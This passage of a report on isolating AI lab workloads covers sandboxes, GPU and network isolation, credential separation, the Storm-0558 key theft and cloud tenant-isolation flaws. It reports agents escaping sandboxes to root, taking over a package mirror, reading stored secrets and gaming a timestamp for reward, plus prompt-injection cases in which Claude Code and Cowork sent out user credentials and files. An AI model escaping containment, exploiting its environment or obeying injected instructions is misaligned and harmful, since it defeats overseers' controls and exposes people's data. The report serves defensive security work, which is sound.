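Many operators combine the two by running containers inside a virtual machine. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports tests of small virtual machines running directly on physical hardware and of containers running inside a larger virtual machine. In the second arrangement, code that escapes its container can reach the other containers in the same virtual machine but not the physical host.

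### Separate hosts, clusters and accounts

The methods described so far divide up a single computer, but laboratories run their work on thousands. They usually use Kubernetes, software that assigns containers to machines and restarts containers that fail. Kubernetes calls each machine a node and each small group of containers a pod. Its control plane, the software that issues instructions, includes an API server through which people and programs make requests.

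A Kubernetes namespace, which is unrelated to the Linux feature of the same name, groups a team's pods so that an administrator can give them their own names, permissions and quotas. It does not give them their own machines or kernel. According to Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, any pod can communicate with any other by default, and the internal directory of services allows lookups across all namespaces. Alibaba Cloud warns its customers that a team with access to one namespace can list all the others.

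Administrators can add network policies to restrict this traffic, but Kubernetes ignores them unless the networking plugin supports them. A team may therefore believe the traffic is restricted when it isn't. For tenants who run untrusted code, AWS's *Tenant Isolation* recommends both strict network policies and sandboxes such as gVisor or Firecracker.

Namespaces do not protect a cluster from its administrators or from an intruder who has an administrator's credentials. Either can read the credentials stored in every namespace, change the policies, and start a pod on any node with that node's own files attached. According to OpenAI, its agents gained equivalent rights in July 2026 over a cluster belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

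With dedicated hosts, the operator reserves certain nodes for one tenant. An intruder who escapes from a container there finds only that tenant's containers and storage. But the tenants still share the API server, and a skilled intruder could reach other nodes by using the permissions of a Kubernetes program that runs on every node. Dedicated hosts do not slow the code down, but they waste capacity because other tenants cannot use what is left idle. Google Cloud cites the need for fewer machines as a reason to put several tenants on one node.

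A separate cluster has its own API server and administrators, so a stolen administrator credential exposes one cluster instead of all of them. If the clusters share a cloud account, an administrator of that account can still change or delete all of them. The main drawback is the extra work of configuring and updating each cluster, though cloud providers do some of it.

A separate cloud account isolates code further, with its own administrators, permissions and spending limits. The two accounts still share the provider's hardware and staff, and often the company's login system. Permissions in one account can also give access to another, as they did from Microsoft's test tenant to its corporate environment. A second account therefore provides little isolation if a laboratory grants the programs in it broad access to the first.

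### What GPUs change

gVisor protects the host by keeping programs away from its kernel, but a program that uses a GPU has to communicate with the GPU's driver, and the driver runs inside that kernel. The design in gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) passes requests through to the host's driver. It expressly does not aim to isolate GPU workloads from one another beyond what the driver and hardware already do. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* accordingly warns that gVisor does not mitigate all vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's drivers, and tells customers not to let sandboxed pods take turns on one GPU.

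The container toolkit, which connects containers to the GPU, also runs with high privilege. A flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit once let a maliciously built container escape to the host. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* criticizes the standard installation for loading four proprietary kernel modules on every node of a cluster, even those that never run GPU work. Edera has a commercial interest here too, but operators can address the problem by keeping GPU software off the machines that run untrusted code.

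A virtual machine avoids the shared driver if it has a GPU to itself. The software described in Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* gives the virtual machine the physical device, which nothing else can be using. Some GPUs can appear as several smaller devices if the hardware and driver support it. Otherwise, a sandbox occupies a whole GPU even if it needs one for only a few seconds.

Data can also leak between jobs that use the same GPU one after the other. When a job ends, the GPU's memory may still hold model weights, training examples or users' requests. If neither the driver nor the operator clears it, the next job may be able to read what is left. Operators can prevent this by wiping the memory or resetting the device before another team gets it, but this takes time on an expensive chip.

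The fast networks between GPUs have a different weakness. In a large training job, thousands of GPUs exchange results after every step. To speed this up, the network hardware lets one machine read and write another's memory directly, without involving the second machine's operating system, so neither the kernel's firewall nor gVisor inspects this traffic. The design suits machines that all work on the same job and don't need to be isolated from each other. If two teams share such a network, the switches and network cards have to keep them separate. An intruder on one training node may still be well placed to reach the other machines in that job.

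Idle chips are expensive, which gives organisations a reason to put several teams on one cluster instead of separating them. Starting a GPU job is slow even without extra isolation. *Firepool* (2026) reports that at LinkedIn, a pod on a node with current NVIDIA chips took 20 to 35 seconds to start when its 12.2-gigabyte software image was already on the node, and nearly 50 seconds when eight pods started together. LinkedIn keeps a pool of GPU capacity ready to avoid the wait. A small virtual machine adds only a second or two, which is minor compared with these delays. Reserving GPUs for one team while another waits costs more.

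### Confidential computing

Sandboxes protect the host from the code inside them. Confidential computing does the reverse, using hardware to keep a workload's code and data encrypted in memory or otherwise inaccessible to the host's operating system. The processor and GPU also produce cryptographic evidence that they are genuine and correctly configured, and a key server can withhold the key to the model weights until it has checked this evidence.

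OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) described how weights could stay encrypted in storage and on the host until they reached the GPU. A laboratory could also encrypt them for particular GPUs so that no others could use them. An intruder who took over the host, or a cloud provider's engineer with access to the machine, would then get only encrypted data. The method works alongside virtual machines, and NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes running the confidential workload in a Kata virtual machine with a GPU assigned to it.

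Confidential computing does not restrain code already inside the protected area. If a training job can read the weights and has a route to the internet, a malicious package in that job can still send them out. Confidential computing also cannot stop someone with valid credentials from requesting the weights through an approved program, or stop the host from shutting the job down. In 2024, OpenAI considered the GPU version of the technology immature and noted that the versions for ordinary processors had a history of vulnerabilities.

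### Placing three workloads

A routine training job should run in ordinary containers on dedicated hosts, preferably in a cluster that runs no untrusted code. Staff wrote the training program, and it needs direct access to the GPU drivers and the fast network. A stronger sandbox would achieve little because the main thing to protect, the weights, would be inside it. gVisor's *Performance Guide* makes the same argument about a trusted database, where an attacker who compromises the database already has the data and doesn't need to escape the sandbox. The laboratory should focus on keeping other people's code off these machines. Confidential computing is a useful addition if the laboratory also needs to protect against the cloud provider.

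When a reinforcement learning run executes model-written code, the training program should run with the routine training jobs, and the model's code should run on separate machines without GPUs, weights or reference answers. Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard* demonstrates this arrangement, running the model's code inside gVisor. Ray, a widely used framework for spreading work across machines, gained an experimental gVisor library in August 2026, according to *Announcing Native Sandboxing in Ray* (Moritz, Kim and Zhang, 2026).

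gVisor on dedicated hosts is a reasonable minimum for this code. A run may need a fresh sandbox for each of millions of attempts, so cost matters, and Tencent's results show that gVisor rarely changes the score. A plain container is too weak because training can reward an escape, as it did when OpenAI's agent took over its environment to change a timestamp. As models get better at finding kernel flaws, the sandboxes should move to small virtual machines, a change OpenAI has announced for its own. Virtual machines start more slowly, but this matters less for research than for a product because research depends more on how many attempts finish in a day than on how quickly each one starts.

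Each run of a cyber evaluation needs its own virtual machine, on dedicated hosts in a separate cluster and a separate cloud account. The task is to find and exploit flaws, so an agent could raise its score by exploiting any weakness in the sandbox. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's agents independently gained root access to the virtual machine that held their sandbox. Agents also identified a recently disclosed flaw in a Linux machine beneath their test environment and read 956 of the company's stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If each run has its own virtual machine, root access exposes no other run. A separate account that holds nothing else leaves few secrets to find. The overhead is tolerable because these evaluations are fewer and longer than training attempts, so start-up takes a smaller share of the time.

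The laboratory should review its own additions to this setup most closely. Anthropic found that gVisor and the hypervisors in its products were dependable, but a network filter it built itself failed.

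## How are network routes and credentials kept apart?

A sandbox protects the machine it runs on, but code that stays inside it can still do harm over the network, such as by sending data to an outside server or logging in to a neighbouring system. A laboratory prevents this by limiting which systems the code can contact and which credentials it can use.

### Blocking traffic by default

The usual advice is to block all traffic leaving an environment, which security engineers call egress, and then permit the few connections that the work needs. NIST, the US standards institute, includes this rule in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. As worded on myctrl.tools, *SC-7(5) Deny By Default — Allow By Exception* covers traffic in both directions and permits only essential, approved connections. An agent could still reach any unlisted destination if the rule blocked only known bad ones,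 though that would be more convenient.

Docker's *Policies* describes three network settings for agent sandboxes. The loosest has no restrictions. The middle one blocks traffic except to destinations on an allowlist, which includes AI providers, package registries, code-hosting sites and common cloud services. The strictest blocks everything, even the connection to the model, until the user permits it. The middle setting suits most programmers, but many of the sites it permits accept uploads from anyone with an account, so an agent could use them to send data out.

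Anthropic's Cowork agent has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its allowlist included them. An outsider reported that a malicious file in a user's workspace could lead the agent to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter would allow the upload because the destination was permitted. Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as permission to use every function available at that address. It fixed the flaw by relaying traffic through a proxy that rejects any request to Anthropic without the virtual machine's own session token.

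A filter can also misidentify where traffic is going. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's sandboxing tool relies on the destination name the program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to reach hosts not on the list. A stricter proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again, but takes more work to set up. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. For cloud deployments, Anthropic therefore suggests running agents in a private network with no internet gateway, behind a firewall that permits traffic only to the proxy.

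Research jobs also need services such as the cloud provider's storage, which they would normally reach at a public internet address. A private link gives the service an address inside the laboratory's own network instead. In 2024, OpenAI used private links extensively, including for the storage that held its model weights, and this kept its allowlist short. A private link still connects the job to the service, though, and the service may be connected to other systems.

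Packages come from public registries, so a private link cannot replace the internet route. Sandboxes can instead get packages from an internal mirror and web pages from a web cache, which lets the laboratory inspect and log the traffic in one place. OpenAI also wanted mirrors for reliability. But unless somebody fills the mirror in advance, it has to contact the internet whenever a sandbox requests something new.

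### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory tests an agent in a container and also has a package mirror and a second cluster where other agents practise browsing the web. The cloud control plane creates and configures machines and networks. In the table below, an arrow means the system on the left can send requests that the system on the right will act on.

| Connection | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Container → internet | None; the cloud network allows it by default |
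| Container → mirror | Installing packages |
| Container → control plane | Reading the container's own settings |
| Mirror → internet | Downloading new packages |
| Mirror → control plane | Managing the mirror's storage |
| Mirror → browsing cluster | Copying packages to a store there |
| Control plane → browsing cluster | Starting and configuring machines |
| Browsing cluster → internet | Practising on live websites |

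Assume that an agent can take over any system to which it can send requests. This is too pessimistic for most software, but it is a sensible assumption for a cyber evaluation, in which the agent's task is to find and exploit flaws. The agent then has five routes to the internet:

- directly
- through the mirror
- through the mirror and the browsing cluster
- through the control plane and the browsing cluster
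- through the mirror, the control plane and the browsing cluster

Removing the container's direct internet connection, the obvious first step, leaves four other routes open. An engineer who then tries to open a website from the container will see the attempt fail and may wrongly conclude that the container is isolated. Removing the mirror's own internet connection as well leaves three routes, all of which end at the browsing cluster.

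Disconnecting the browsing cluster from the internet would eliminate those three, but its agents need the web. It also would not be enough, because the container could still send instructions to the control plane, which can create new connections. An agent that took over the control plane could restore the direct route.

The better solution is to leave the browsing cluster online and prevent the container from reaching it. The laboratory removes the mirror's connection to the browsing cluster, and both the container's and the mirror's connections to the control plane. In total, it has removed five of the eight connections. The container can now reach only the mirror, and the mirror cannot start any connections.

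After these cuts, the mirror can no longer download packages, so somebody has to run a separate downloader that delivers approved ones to it. A task that needs an unapproved package will fail. If the downloader identifies missing packages by reading a list of requests from the mirror, that list carries some information out of the test environment.

The example shows a general rule that isolation depends on every path, including those through shared services. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a version of this rule. Lampson considered how to run a program on private data without letting it leak the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would work, but he considered that impractical. He proposed instead that any program it calls must be either trusted or also confined.

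The laboratory can therefore either confine the mirror, as in the example, or trust it. To trust it, the laboratory must believe both that the supplier is honest and that no agent can take the mirror over. OpenAI's agents took over a mirror in 2026, so confinement is the safer choice for tests of capable models.

Lampson also noted that a program can leak data by leaving it in storage for another program to read. Containers that only install packages should therefore not have write access to the mirror.

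A map like this includes only the connections people know about. Lampson doubted in 1973 that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and a laboratory's clusters are far more complex than the computers of that time. Mapping is still useful because it finds routes that engineers deliberately created and then forgot to count.

### Who can change the rules

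In a cloud, network rules are settings that anyone with the right credential can change by sending a request to the control plane. A container that holds such a credential is isolated only until it uses the credential. Even without permission to edit its own firewall, a container can get around it if it can start another machine with looser rules and work from there. A workload must therefore have no way to change its own network rules, directly or through another service. This makes the control plane part of the boundary, even when it has no internet connection.

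An agent that becomes root inside a virtual machine can switch off a firewall running there, but it cannot switch off one on the host without first escaping. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine. Two operate outside the machine's kernel and would keep working if the agent became root. Anthropic relies mainly on these two and keeps the other four minimal.

A mechanism for granting exceptions is another way around the rules. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, so a misleading instruction or a tired user's approval can let a command run without them. In Cowork's original design, no component had the authority to grant exceptions. This was safer but less convenient, because there was no way around a restriction that turned out to be wrong.

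Engineers often change network rules by editing files, which automated pipelines then apply. In 2024, OpenAI managed its research infrastructure this way. The pipelines enforced the expected configuration, usually several times a day, so an unauthorised change might not have lasted long. Merging a change required approval from more than one person. Because the pipelines had access to secrets, OpenAI also limited who could start them.

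Such a pipeline should appear separately on the map, with an arrow to the control plane. This matters more now that agents write much of the code at AI laboratories. An agent with no access to the control plane might still propose a change to its firewall, and if a reviewer approves the change without reading it closely, the pipeline will apply it.

### Separate identities

Any connection that remains open needs a credential that determines what the caller may do. An identity system checks logins and issues these credentials. If research and production share one identity system, an intruder who takes it over can create valid logins for both. With separate systems, a stolen research login should not work in production.

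Microsoft employees who work on production systems use dedicated accounts, secured workstations and hardware tokens, according to the company's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). They cannot read email or browse the web from that environment, because intruders commonly use both to steal accounts. This is inconvenient because staff have to switch between two accounts and often two computers.

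Programs also need identities. When a job starts, the platform that launched it can confirm to an identity service which job it is, and the service then issues a short-lived credential naming that job. A long job renews its credential as it runs. NIST names two established protocols, SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0, that companies can use to identify agents and control their access.

NIST is also considering a project to demonstrate how this would work, proposed in the draft paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the central idea is that a company should be able to identify each agent instead of letting agents act anonymously through shared credentials.

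Anthropic has not settled whether an agent that works for an employee should have its own permissions or inherit the employee's, and expects some mixture of the two. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and each session gets a token with narrower permissions. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's login.

To see the effect of separate identities, suppose a laboratory runs an evaluation 1,000 times, and each run lasts two hours and needs one private folder. The laboratory could give every run the same credential and replace it every 30 days, or it could give each run its own credential that opens only that run's folder and expires when the run ends.

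| | One shared credential | 1,000 separate credentials |
|---|---|---|
| A leak exposes | 1,000 folders for up to 30 days | One folder for up to two hours |
| Revoking the leaked credential stops | Every run that is still going | One run |
| The log shows | That some run opened the folder | Which run opened the folder |

Thirty days is 720 hours, so the shared credential exposes up to 720,000 folder-hours, compared with two for a separate credential. The numbers would change with different assumptions, but the gap would be large under any realistic ones.

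The difference in revocation may matter more during an incident. If staff share a credential, they must either revoke it and stop everyone's work or leave the intruder with access while they investigate. They may hesitate to revoke it, especially if they are not yet sure anything is wrong. With separate credentials, they can stop one suspicious run with little disruption and restart it if they were mistaken.

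Shared credentials also slow the investigation, because staff have to work out which run was responsible from other evidence, such as network addresses and times, as Alibaba's team did with ROME. NIST's catalogue lists shared accounts among the account types that organisations may wish to prohibit, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings*. Shared credentials persist because they are easy to set up and seem harmless when every job needs the same access. OpenAI gave many of its research workloads one credential for the package mirror, and stopped giving it to new workloads in July 2026 after agents had misused it.

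Separate credentials help much less if they all carry the same broad permissions. If each one opened every folder, the log would improve and revocation would be easier, but a single leak would still expose every file. Short credential lifetimes also help less against agents than against people, because an agent can copy a folder within minutes of finding a credential.

### Temporary access and hidden secrets

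Employee access can also be set to expire, so that an intruder who takes over an account may be able to reach very little. In 2024, OpenAI described an internal service called AccessManager, through which staff request access to a particular resource and which sends each request to the people authorised to approve it. Access to sensitive resources ends after a set period unless the employee renews it. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest suitable role, because staff may otherwise ask for broad ones.

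Access to the storage that held model weights required more than one approver. NIST calls this dual authorization and recommends it against malicious insiders. It also helps against stolen logins, since an intruder would need to deceive or compromise a second person. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* advises rotating approvers so that two people have less chance to conspire. Waiting for a second approver could delay an urgent response, so a laboratory might sensibly require two people to approve copying the weights but let anyone on duty stop a suspicious evaluation.

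Approvers also check less carefully as requests accumulate. Anthropic found this among users of Claude Code, who approved about 93% of its permission requests. Those users were supervising their own agents, and a colleague guarding model weights would probably take more care. Even so, two-person approval is likely to work best for rare and serious actions, such as exporting weights or opening a new network route.

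An agent cannot leak a credential that it never receives. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into running a malicious prompt in Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary instructions with one to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The defences in the model itself were of little use because the instruction appeared to come from the user. Limiting which files the agent could read, or where it could send data, would have prevented the leak.

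A laboratory can keep the real credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without a credential, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the credential and forwards the request. Docker gives the agent a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential, so a stolen placeholder doesn't work elsewhere.

While it runs, the agent can still use the credential through the proxy, so the credential needs narrow permissions. The proxy also holds many secrets in one place and accepts requests from untrusted code, which makes it another shared service for the laboratory to protect. Credentials are also often left in places by accident, and Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a folder of code can expose some.

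### The key that opened both systems

All these arrangements rely on the identity system to tell genuine credentials from forged ones. A 2023 intrusion at Microsoft showed how much can depend on a single key.

When a user logs in to a large online service, the identity system usually issues a token, a digital statement of who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. Other services check the signature instead of asking for the password again, so anyone who steals the key can create a token in any user's name.

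Microsoft had two identity systems, one for consumers and one for organisations, each with its own signing keys. A consumer key should have worked only for personal accounts. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen consumer key from 2016 to read organisations' email as well. Its victims included the US State and Commerce Departments, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, an official US panel of government and private-sector experts, linked the group to the Chinese government in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

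This was possible because the 2016 key was still valid, although Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after the process contributed to a major outage. It also had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old.

The other failure was in the check on tokens. In 2018, Microsoft began publishing a combined list of the information needed to verify consumer and organisational tokens, for applications that served both. Its standard software checked that a signature was valid but did not automatically check that the key belonged to the right identity system. The mail service's developers assumed it did both. After they adopted the combined list in 2022, organisational mailboxes accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.

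The key could now open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. A network diagram would not have revealed this, because the two identity systems were still separate and the intruders read the mail through the same public web page as ordinary users. The mail service treated credentials from both systems as equivalent, so the intruders did not need a route from the consumer system to the organisational one.

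The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion when it noticed unusual access to its email on 15 June. The next day it saw alerts from a rule it had written for a log available only to customers who paid extra, and it contacted Microsoft. Microsoft cancelled the key later that month. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

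Nobody has publicly established how the intruders obtained the key. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and the use of a quantum computer to break its encryption. In September 2023, it gave a probable explanation. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021, and an automatic copy of its memory had accidentally included the key. Staff had moved the copy from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. Storm-0558 had later compromised an engineer's account with access to that environment.

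The evidence does not support this account of a secret leaving production through a routine transfer. Microsoft never found a memory copy that contained the key. Soon after publishing the account, Microsoft realised it was inaccurate, but it told the board only in November 2023 and corrected the account publicly only in March 2024. It still thought it most likely that staff errors had let the key out of the signing environment and that the intruders had found it through an engineer's account. Because Microsoft had not kept the relevant logs, it could not show when the theft happened or whether the intruders had taken other keys. In April 2025, its security chief was still referring to methods that "we suspect the actor used", according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025).

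The corporate network offered a possible route. Storm-0558 had broken into it in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had acquired, and had looked for information about identity systems. Microsoft's rules at the time did not forbid moving memory copies out of the signing environment, but they do now.

The board recommended several practices, each already in use at one or more large cloud providers. One is to keep a record of every token issued and reject any token not in it. This would have stopped the forged tokens even though their signatures were valid, but it does not work for outside services that rely on the provider's logins. Another is to give each customer a separate key, so a stolen key exposes only that customer's data. The board also recommended replacing keys automatically, for example every month. That would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023, although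 a thief who still had access to where Microsoft kept its keys could have stolen the replacement.

Microsoft has since made its signing keys harder to steal. In September 2024 it announced that it had moved them into dedicated security hardware and was replacing them automatically, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). By November 2025, it had also moved about 95% of the machines that sign organisational tokens to confidential computing.

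AI laboratories can inherit this kind of risk from their suppliers. In 2024, OpenAI used Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system for organisations, for logins to its research infrastructure. Microsoft was confident that Storm-0558 had used the stolen key only against email, but the key could also have been used against other applications that did not check tokens properly. A laboratory cannot inspect its supplier's signing system, but it can present a valid research token to each of its production services and check that the service rejects it.

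## How often does isolation between tenants fail?

Nobody publishes a true failure rate for isolation between tenants (the customers, teams or workloads that share infrastructure). Cloud providers do not disclose how many attacks their boundaries withstand. Outsiders learn of a flaw only if someone finds it and makes it public, so the evidence consists of individual cases. Researchers have broken isolation at every layer, from database services down to processors, and were still doing so in 2026. In most of these cases, nobody has found signs that a criminal or a spy used the flaw. The clearest exception is a long series of attacks on research clusters whose owners had left them open to the internet.

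AI laboratories depend on this isolation both in the clouds where they rent machines and databases alongside other customers, and in their own clusters, where every team's job and every agent's sandbox is a tenant.

### Cloud services

The best-documented cases all come from Microsoft's Azure. In August 2021, Wiz found that a customer of Cosmos DB, one of Azure's main database services, could obtain the keys to other customers' databases. This exposed several thousand customers. Wiz's *How we broke the cloud with two lines of code* (2021) describes a chain of configuration mistakes, which Wiz named ChaosDB, in a built-in notebook for exploring data. The mistakes let a user gain higher rights on the machine that ran the notebook and then reach Microsoft's internal network without restriction.

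That network held far more than one customer's data. The researchers collected 25 of Microsoft's internal secrets and used six of them to log in as administrators to more than 100 of the service's management panels. The secrets also worked from the open internet, so an intruder could have kept this access after leaving the notebook.

Microsoft switched on the notebook feature, which dated from 2019, for every Cosmos DB database in February 2021, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Azure security flaw left thousands of cloud databases vulnerable to hackers*. Many customers were therefore exposed through a tool they had never chosen to use. Microsoft closed the hole within 48 hours of Wiz's report. It confirmed the flaw but said its investigation indicated that nobody, including the researchers, had used it to read customer data. In Insurance Journal's *Microsoft Warns Thousands of Cloud Customers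 of Exposed Databases* (2021), Wiz's Ami Luttwak warned that someone could have copied keys even from customers Microsoft had not notified, and that those keys would still work until the customers changed them.

A month later, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed a flaw in Azure Container Instances, a service that runs customers' containers. Microsoft expected some containers to fail, so it gave each customer a separate virtual machine as a second boundary. Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* reports that the service used an October 2016 version of runc, the standard program for starting containers, with at least two published flaws that let an attacker escape a container. The researchers used one of these flaws to escape their container but were still confined to their own virtual machine.

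They got further because one of Microsoft's services sent that machine a credential with rights over the whole cluster. Microsoft didn't need to send it, because the receiving program accepted anonymous requests. With the credential, they could run commands in any container in the cluster, including the one that controlled the cluster. That cluster held about 100 customer workloads, and each region had a few dozen such clusters. Unit 42 later found another way to take over a cluster, which Microsoft also fixed.

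Microsoft said in *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerability in Azure Container Instances Service* (2021) that it had found no unauthorised access to customer data. It notified customers whose containers had shared a cluster with the researchers and advised them to revoke privileged credentials. Unit 42 knew of no attacks.

A later attempt on the same service gives some evidence that the second boundary works when nothing undermines it. *Azure Container Instances Escape* (2022) describes how a researcher escaped from a container in November 2021, after the Azurescape fixes, because some old uses of runc remained. The researcher then looked for a way to take over the cluster but found none. The machine served only one account, so no other customer's data was reachable.

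In January 2022, Wiz reported a flaw it called ExtraReplica in Azure's hosted version of PostgreSQL, a popular database. The flaw let one customer read the databases of others in the same region. According to Microsoft's *Azure Database for PostgreSQL Flexible Server Privilege Escalation and Remote Code Execution* (2022), three protections failed together: a customer could gain excessive rights on a server, the network did not properly separate customers' servers from one another, and the check on a connecting server's identity was too loose. Customers who had chosen private network access were not exposed. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw to read customer data, but the number of exposed databases remained unclear. Microsoft paid Wiz a $40,000 bounty, according to SecurityWeek.

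Wiz returned to Cosmos DB in November 2025 and found a worse problem than in 2021. Cosmos DB ran each customer's queries in a restricted environment on a query service that many customers shared, and Wiz's researchers escaped from that environment. The machines they reached stored no customer databases, but the query service could use a master key to retrieve the access key of any Cosmos DB account in any region. According to Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, an attacker could have read and changed every database in the service and looked up a chosen organisation's databases in an internal directory.

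Microsoft also stores data there for its own services, including Teams, Copilot and Entra ID, the login system OpenAI used for its research infrastructure in 2024. Wiz did not report entering those databases, but it considered them exposed. Microsoft reviewed its access logs and found no unauthorised activity beyond Wiz's testing. It has since removed the master key.

Providers tend to publish how quickly they repaired a flaw, but customers are at risk for longer than the repair takes. The table includes another Cosmos DB flaw, from 2022, for which Microsoft (2022) gave unusually exact dates.

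| Case | Time open before the report | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosDB | Unpublished; the feature dated from 2019 | Less than 48 hours |
| Azurescape | Unpublished; the runc version dated from 2016 | "Shortly after" the report |
| ExtraReplica | Unpublished | 48 hours for access between customers, about six weeks for the rest |
| Cosmos DB notebooks, 2022 | 53 days | 2 days |
| CosmosEscape | Unpublished | 2 days for an emergency block, 8 months for the redesign |

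The 2022 flaw was also much harder to exploit. An attacker would have had to guess a random 128-bit session identifier while the session was active, which was an hour at most. Microsoft knew when the flaw had appeared, so it searched the logs for the whole period and found no sign of malicious guessing.

### AI platforms

Isolating tenants is harder for companies that host AI models, because their customers upload models and containers that can carry code. In 2024, Wiz published findings on three such platforms. At Hugging Face, the researchers uploaded a model that ran their code on shared servers, and the privileges they gained there could have exposed other customers' private models. Replicate, a service for running models, passed different customers' requests through a shared queue. The researchers gained access to the queue and could have read or altered other customers' prompts and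 results. At SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models, they became administrators of the cluster and found customers' credentials for outside cloud services.

All three companies confirmed the findings and fixed the flaws, which took SAP from January to May 2024. None reported that an attacker had used the flaws, and none published how long they had existed. These products normally run customers' code, so the failure in each case was that the code could reach more than it should have. Hugging Face separately disclosed in May 2024 that an intruder might have read some of the secrets that customers stored with their hosted applications.

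The cases from 2026 are cruder. Astron Agent, a platform for building AI agents, ran the code in users' workflows without a sandbox by default, so one tenant's code could affect others. GCVE's vulnerability list *CWE-653 Improper Isolation or Compartmentalization* includes the flaw with an October 2026 date. In June, the vulnerability search service Vulners listed a flaw in ChromaDB, a database that AI applications use to look up documents. Any logged-in user could read, change or delete any tenant's data because the software never checked the user's permissions.

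In August, Apache, an open-source foundation, disclosed a related flaw in CloudStack, its software for running private clouds. The flaw let one tenant tamper with another's Kubernetes cluster. Organisations install these three products on their own machines, so no single provider can patch every copy, and nobody knows how many remain unpatched.

### Container and GPU software

A flaw in the container runtime runc affects almost everyone who runs containers, not just one cloud provider. On 5 November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three ways for a container to escape to the host. BeyondMachines' *container escape vulnerabilities discovered in runc container runtime* reports that two of them affected every known version. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) attributes one of those two to an incomplete fix from 2019, so users who had installed that fix were still partly exposed six years later.

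To exploit these flaws, an attacker has to influence how a container is set up, for example by supplying the file that describes how to build it. A laboratory whose staff write every such file is therefore at less risk than one that runs containers from outside vendors, as many do for reinforcement learning. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) rates the severity of at least two of the flaws at 7.3 out of 10. Sarai's *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (2025) explains that the maintainers had sent the advisory privately on 16 October to companies that ship the software. Amazon released updates for its container services on the day of the public announcement, and nobody had reported an attack by then.

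In September 2024, NVIDIA issued a fix for an escape flaw that Wiz had found in its container toolkit. That fix was also incomplete, and NVIDIA published another in February 2025. Wiz then found a different escape, which NVIDIA fixed in July 2025. The toolkit is standard on rented GPU machines. If a provider let several customers' containers share one of these machines, a customer who exploited such a flaw would have left no boundary between them. NVIDIA confirmed the flaws, and neither company reported attacks.

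Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, counted the flaws published for five isolation programs in the 24 months to May 2026. They assumed a single organisation running untrusted code on its own machines and excluded attacks by one tenant on another. Their counts are still relevant because code that escapes to a shared host may reach the other tenants there.

| Program | Type | Published flaws | Flaws that could allow escape |
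|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Container | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker | Small virtual machine | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Small virtual machine | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun | Small virtual machine | 0 | 0 |

The flaws in the virtual machine programs were new in 2026. Nobody had demonstrated a complete takeover of the host through Firecracker, but one of its flaws let an attacker overwrite host files. Over the same period, the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws, and these matter far more for containers than for virtual machines.

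A fix protects tenants only after operators install it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the isolation programs usually had fixes ready on the day a flaw became public, but the sandbox products built on them varied widely in how up to date they were. Some were current, while Arrakis had not updated its copy of Cloud Hypervisor since February 2025, more than 15 months before the study.

### Hardware

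Data can also leak between tenants through the chips they share. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. It let a program read data that another program had left in the chip's fast local memory. The researchers demonstrated this by reconstructing a chatbot's answers to another user on the same machine. The manufacturers confirmed that the flaw affected some of their products and began issuing fixes. NVIDIA's chips, which most AI laboratories use for training, did not have this flaw.

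Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, an attack that let a customer's virtual machine infer secrets from the host software that managed it, in September 2025. It affected several generations of AMD processors and some older Intel ones. On one AMD design it leaked 32 bytes per second, so copying a terabyte of model weights would take about 1,000 years. But an encryption key can be as short as 32 bytes, which would take about a second to copy once the attacker had located it. Linux developers released a fix that had little effect on system performance.

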